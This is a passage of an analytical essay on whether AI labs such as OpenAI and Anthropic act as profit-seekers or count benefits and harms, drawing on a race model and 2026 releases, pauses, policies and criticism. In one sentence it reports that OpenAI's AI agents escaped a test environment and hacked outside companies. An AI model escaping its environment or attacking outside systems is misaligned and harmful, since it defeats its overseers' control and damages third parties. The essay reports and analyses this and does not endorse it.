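| Anthropic's purpose | The long-term benefit of humanity | benefit |
| | Responsible development | harm |
| Google DeepMind's mission | AI that benefits humanity | benefit |
| | Building it responsibly | harm |

No clause sets how to weigh benefits against harms, so two directors could agree to every line of the table even if one would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for a decade of medical progress and the other would accept no chance at all.

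The sorting also depends on how one reads "benefit". A catastrophe benefits nobody, so a mission to benefit all of humanity could mean benefits minus harms, which is close to a full-welfare firm's aim. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. This too fits the full-welfare firm, the only firm in the models that counts a rival's gains.

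The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing is the most specific restraint in any of these texts. It applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A lab that would rather help the leader than overtake it has no reason to race for the prize in Gan's model. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does. The April 2026 principles omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and still included it.

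OpenAI has also shortened its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version replaces several sentences with one about AGI that benefits all of humanity, and doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring. Delaware's account of that restructuring still includes safe development in the mission, so the deletion doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about harm.

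A change to the profit term may matter more. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it capped shareholders' returns partly so that the pursuit of unlimited profit would not lead it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Above such a cap, owners gain nothing from more profit, so only the social terms matter. The restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares.

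In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

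Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written more fully about both benefits and harms. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that frontier models should face binding safety tests, as aircraft do, but for the medicines that AI helps to invent, Amodei worried more about regulators slowing progress. This position resembles that of a lab that counts harm in its research and benefit in its services.

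In September Amodei went further and called for slower research "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The value of a month depends on the same reasoning.

### What each kind of lab would do

All these texts fit a firm that counts both benefit and harm, but a company can easily write such things. Its conduct is better evidence, and the models predict different conduct.

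| | Seeks only profit | Values benefits | Counts harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Whatever earns most over time | Closer to cost | Higher where use is dangerous |
| Free access | If free users later pay or attract advertisers | Even if they never do | Only where use is safe |
| Release | As soon as it pays | Early and wide | Late or limited if the model is dangerous |
| Research speed | As fast as the contest rewards | Fast, if customers gain | Slower than a profit-seeker's |
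| Safety effort | What customers, courts and self-preservation require | The same, plus extra care for customers | More, even where nobody would notice |
| Binding rules | If they protect the lab or hold back rivals | If they don't delay useful products | Even if they cost the lab a lot |

Support for a common slowdown is the weakest of these signs, because a lab that cared only about money but believed in the danger would also ask the government to slow everyone down. By Gan's figures, each selfish lab's expected payoff more than triples if all the labs move from racing to the common rule, because they are much more likely to survive. In the lower-risk case, it rises by about a fifth.

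Many people at the labs have asked for something similar. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the signers' acknowledgment that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Harm-internalizing labs and frightened profit-seekers could both sign such a request, so only restraint without a guarantee from rivals would distinguish them.

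### Free service and the use of compute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free service. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and most of them pay nothing. All the value that nonpaying users get from the service is consumer surplus.

Free access looks like the choice of a benefit-valuing firm, but the price is lower than the model predicts. Each answer uses computing power, so a price of zero is below the cost of providing one more answer. In the two-firm market, even a firm that values buyers' gains as highly as its own profit never sells below that cost. Free access therefore suggests that OpenAI expects free users to bring in money later. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version.

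A lab can also limit sales for reasons unrelated to harm. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its latest model was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

How a lab divides its compute is better evidence of its aims than its prices are. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that most of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and only a small share goes to safety work. A lab that mainly valued its present customers would give them more compute, while one that gave heavy weight to catastrophe would move compute from capability research to customers or safety. Anthropic's split looks more like that of a racing lab, though it doesn't show whether the lab races for profit, for future customers or to keep others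 from leading.

### Models the labs held back

At least one lab has held back a model because of possible harms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible prose, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. Wired reported that August that two graduates had published their own version. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It had no commercial product at the time, so the delay cost it almost nothing.

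Anthropic gave up more by delaying Claude's release. According to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and quickly became the best-known chatbot, and Claude wasn't released to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said it released Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. A firm that counts the harm it adds would reason this way, because releasing a model far ahead of the others would speed up the race, while releasing one that only matched them would add little to it. The episode also fits the models' prediction about restraint by one firm, since Anthropic lost ground to its rival.

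In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades in widely used software. It gave the model only to a small number of vetted organisations, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* describes. By November it had divided access between two products, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos.

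Of all the labs' decisions, selling models with safeguards best fits a firm that counts both benefit and harm. The safeguards reduce the harm from each use while the firm keeps selling, much as cleaner fuel reduces a factory's pollution while it keeps producing. But they apply to the finished model and don't slow the research that produced it.

OpenAI has recently shown restraint in training models as well as in releasing them. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not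 training a model". Customers waited only until November for an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Restraint that the government asked for

Some of the limits labs placed on their models in 2026 are not evidence of the labs' aims, because the government required or requested them. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes both cases.

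The White House accord of September 29 was voluntary. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some already had these measures in some form (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

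The accord sets no limit on speed, even though Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown only 17 days earlier (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). All three men's companies signed it. The omission may reflect the government's wishes more than the companies', since President Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

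### Promises and rules that would bind the lab itself

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version of the policy states that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

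In Gan's race, deep restraint by a single lab achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A lab that gave enough weight to outsiders' losses would accept the commercial cost of achieving that quarter, unless it expected a less careful rival to gain from its absence. By dropping the commitment, Anthropic also lost a possible way to influence its rivals, who might slow down if they were sure that Anthropic would.

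Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed a far weaker one, SB 53. Lansing omits that after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In June 2026 Amodei asked for a government power to block models that outside tests showed to be unacceptably risky. Anthropic then circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz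 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

### "Someone worse would lead"

When labs explain why they don't slow down alone, they usually say that a less careful rival would take the lead. Anthropic makes this argument in Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave. In the passage Lansing quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument in its Charter, saying that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society.

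The argument can be sound, because one firm's restraint raises total harm if its rivals are harmful enough. A lab that believes its rivals are that harmful will build as fast as it can even if it counts every outsider's loss, and a lab that cares only about its customers may do the same. The two labs could have identical research budgets and release dates, so the argument makes it much harder to tell from outside which kind a lab is.

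Every lab can argue that it would develop AI better than its rivals. Several have, and each added a competitor to the field. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", in an email later made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented its approach as safer than those of existing labs.

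Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much good a careful newcomer must do to make up for joining the race. With two racing labs the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent, and with three it is 75 percent. In terms of cumulative hazard,

two labs: H = −ln(1 − 0.53) = 0.76

three labs: H = −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.39

To bring the second figure down to the first, the newcomer would have to cut the hazard from every lab's models by about 45 percent. In the model, that takes about seven months of extra safety research, which all the labs would need to have from the start. The real requirement is higher, because racing labs speed up when research becomes less dangerous. A lab could meet it by inventing safety methods that every lab adopts or by helping to bring about a common rule, but not just by being more careful with its own models.

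The same argument appears in international politics. American labs and officials fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead, since developers there release capable models for anyone to download. Trump told reporters that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". If the Chinese government reasons in the same way, each country's fear gives the other a reason to hurry.

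A lab that sincerely holds this view needs to lead only by enough to keep less careful rivals from setting the pace. When it is further ahead than that, it should use the extra time for safety, whereas a profit-seeker would keep the whole lead because every month ahead improves its chance of winning the prize.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Much of the criticism of Anthropic comes from people who share its fear of AI. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company" in a public statement. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision to drop the commitments to pause. By November 24 they had counted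 more than 1,000 signatures.

Some critics have worked inside the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

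Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the main charge. Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It will accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but it will pace its research only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful and customers reward them for it. Some evidence suggests that rivals follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy. But when Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, it gave its rivals a reason to weaken theirs.

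The two sides partly measure different things. Anthropic compares its conduct with that of other labs, while its critics ask how much danger it adds to the world. Anthropic could be the most careful lab and still add the most danger because it is among the fastest. Similarly, Mowshowitz credits the company with costly stands in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but concedes that the best available lab may not be good enough.

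Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants a slowdown at all. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down." An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering days before making the proposal. White House officials called the company's warnings a strategy for slowing its rivals.

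Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI at the time, so it did stand to gain from a pause, which tends to preserve the leader's position. That motive cannot explain why Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown in September, since a pause would do less for companies that were behind. They may have feared a catastrophe or expected that no slowdown would follow.

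### Does profit alone explain the record?

Anthropic lost business after Amodei refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply chain risk. Anthropic was mostly protecting outsiders, as in the harm-internalizing model. But the stand was popular, and within days Claude's app topped Apple's American download chart.

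| Restraint | Who decided | Likely cost to the lab | Possible selfish reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | OpenAI | Almost none | Publicity |
| Claude kept private, 2022–23 | Anthropic | An early lead in chatbots | None obvious |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Anthropic | Government business | Reputation with staff and customers |
| Mythos for vetted users only, April 2026 | Anthropic | Sales to the public | Fear of lawsuits, scarce compute |
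| Withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | US government | 19 days of sales | Legal obligation |
| Pause in training, July 2026 | OpenAI | Research time | Its own security and liability |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Less than two months of a better model | Fear of lawsuits, scarce compute |

The profit motive can explain most of this list. A lab whose computers are running at capacity loses little by withholding a new model, and OpenAI was turning customers away that same month. A lab also has selfish reasons to avoid scandals, lawsuits and its own destruction. The early delay of Claude is the hardest to explain this way, because Anthropic gave up a possible lead in a new market when few customers or regulators were watching. But the delay came before Anthropic had significant revenue or public shareholders, so it is weak evidence about the company today.

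The three explanations also overlap. Free access can increase profit as well as benefit users, and safeguards on Fable protect Anthropic as well as outsiders. The labs' conduct rules out an extreme harm-internalizing firm, which would not race on capability research if it considered the danger so great, unless it thought its rivals were much worse. Their conduct is still consistent with a small weight on harm, enough to delay or restrict a model but too small to slow research.

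### What the stock market changes

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, and its value later fell towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

The company's structure gives it some protection. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special share pays it nothing, elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a fourth, subject to the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Other shareholders elect the remaining three. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so they can block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales feared. But their majority protects whatever weights they choose. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

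Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. These gifts add to the benefits people receive from Anthropic's success and give its leaders an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

Anthropic's financial commitments may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates that it has agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Like the full-welfare firm that had to cover a fixed cost, Anthropic may have to compromise its aims to pay its bills.

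Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, or about 13 percent a month. A pause that set this growth back by one month would have reduced the quarter's revenue by about $2 billion, slightly more than the company's adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. The immediate loss would probably be smaller, because a lab that pauses research can keep selling its existing models. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

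| Event | Seeks only profit | Values benefits | Counts harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's lead over its rivals grows | Keeps the lead | Uses it to give customers more | Spends it on safety |
| Free users cost more than they will ever bring in | Ends free service | Keeps it | Keeps it if use is safe |
| Staff find a danger to outsiders that nobody else could trace to the lab | Continues | Continues if customers are safe | Pauses |
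| The lab misses a revenue target during a pause | Resumes | Resumes if customers would gain | Waits until the danger has fallen |

The third event would be the most revealing, but outsiders would rarely learn of it. Public ownership should make some of the other events easier to observe. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects investors' questions to bring out much more information about companies such as Anthropic. If Anthropic's accounts showed that research's share of compute fell while the company was ahead and its sales were growing, a contest for profit would not easily explain the drop.
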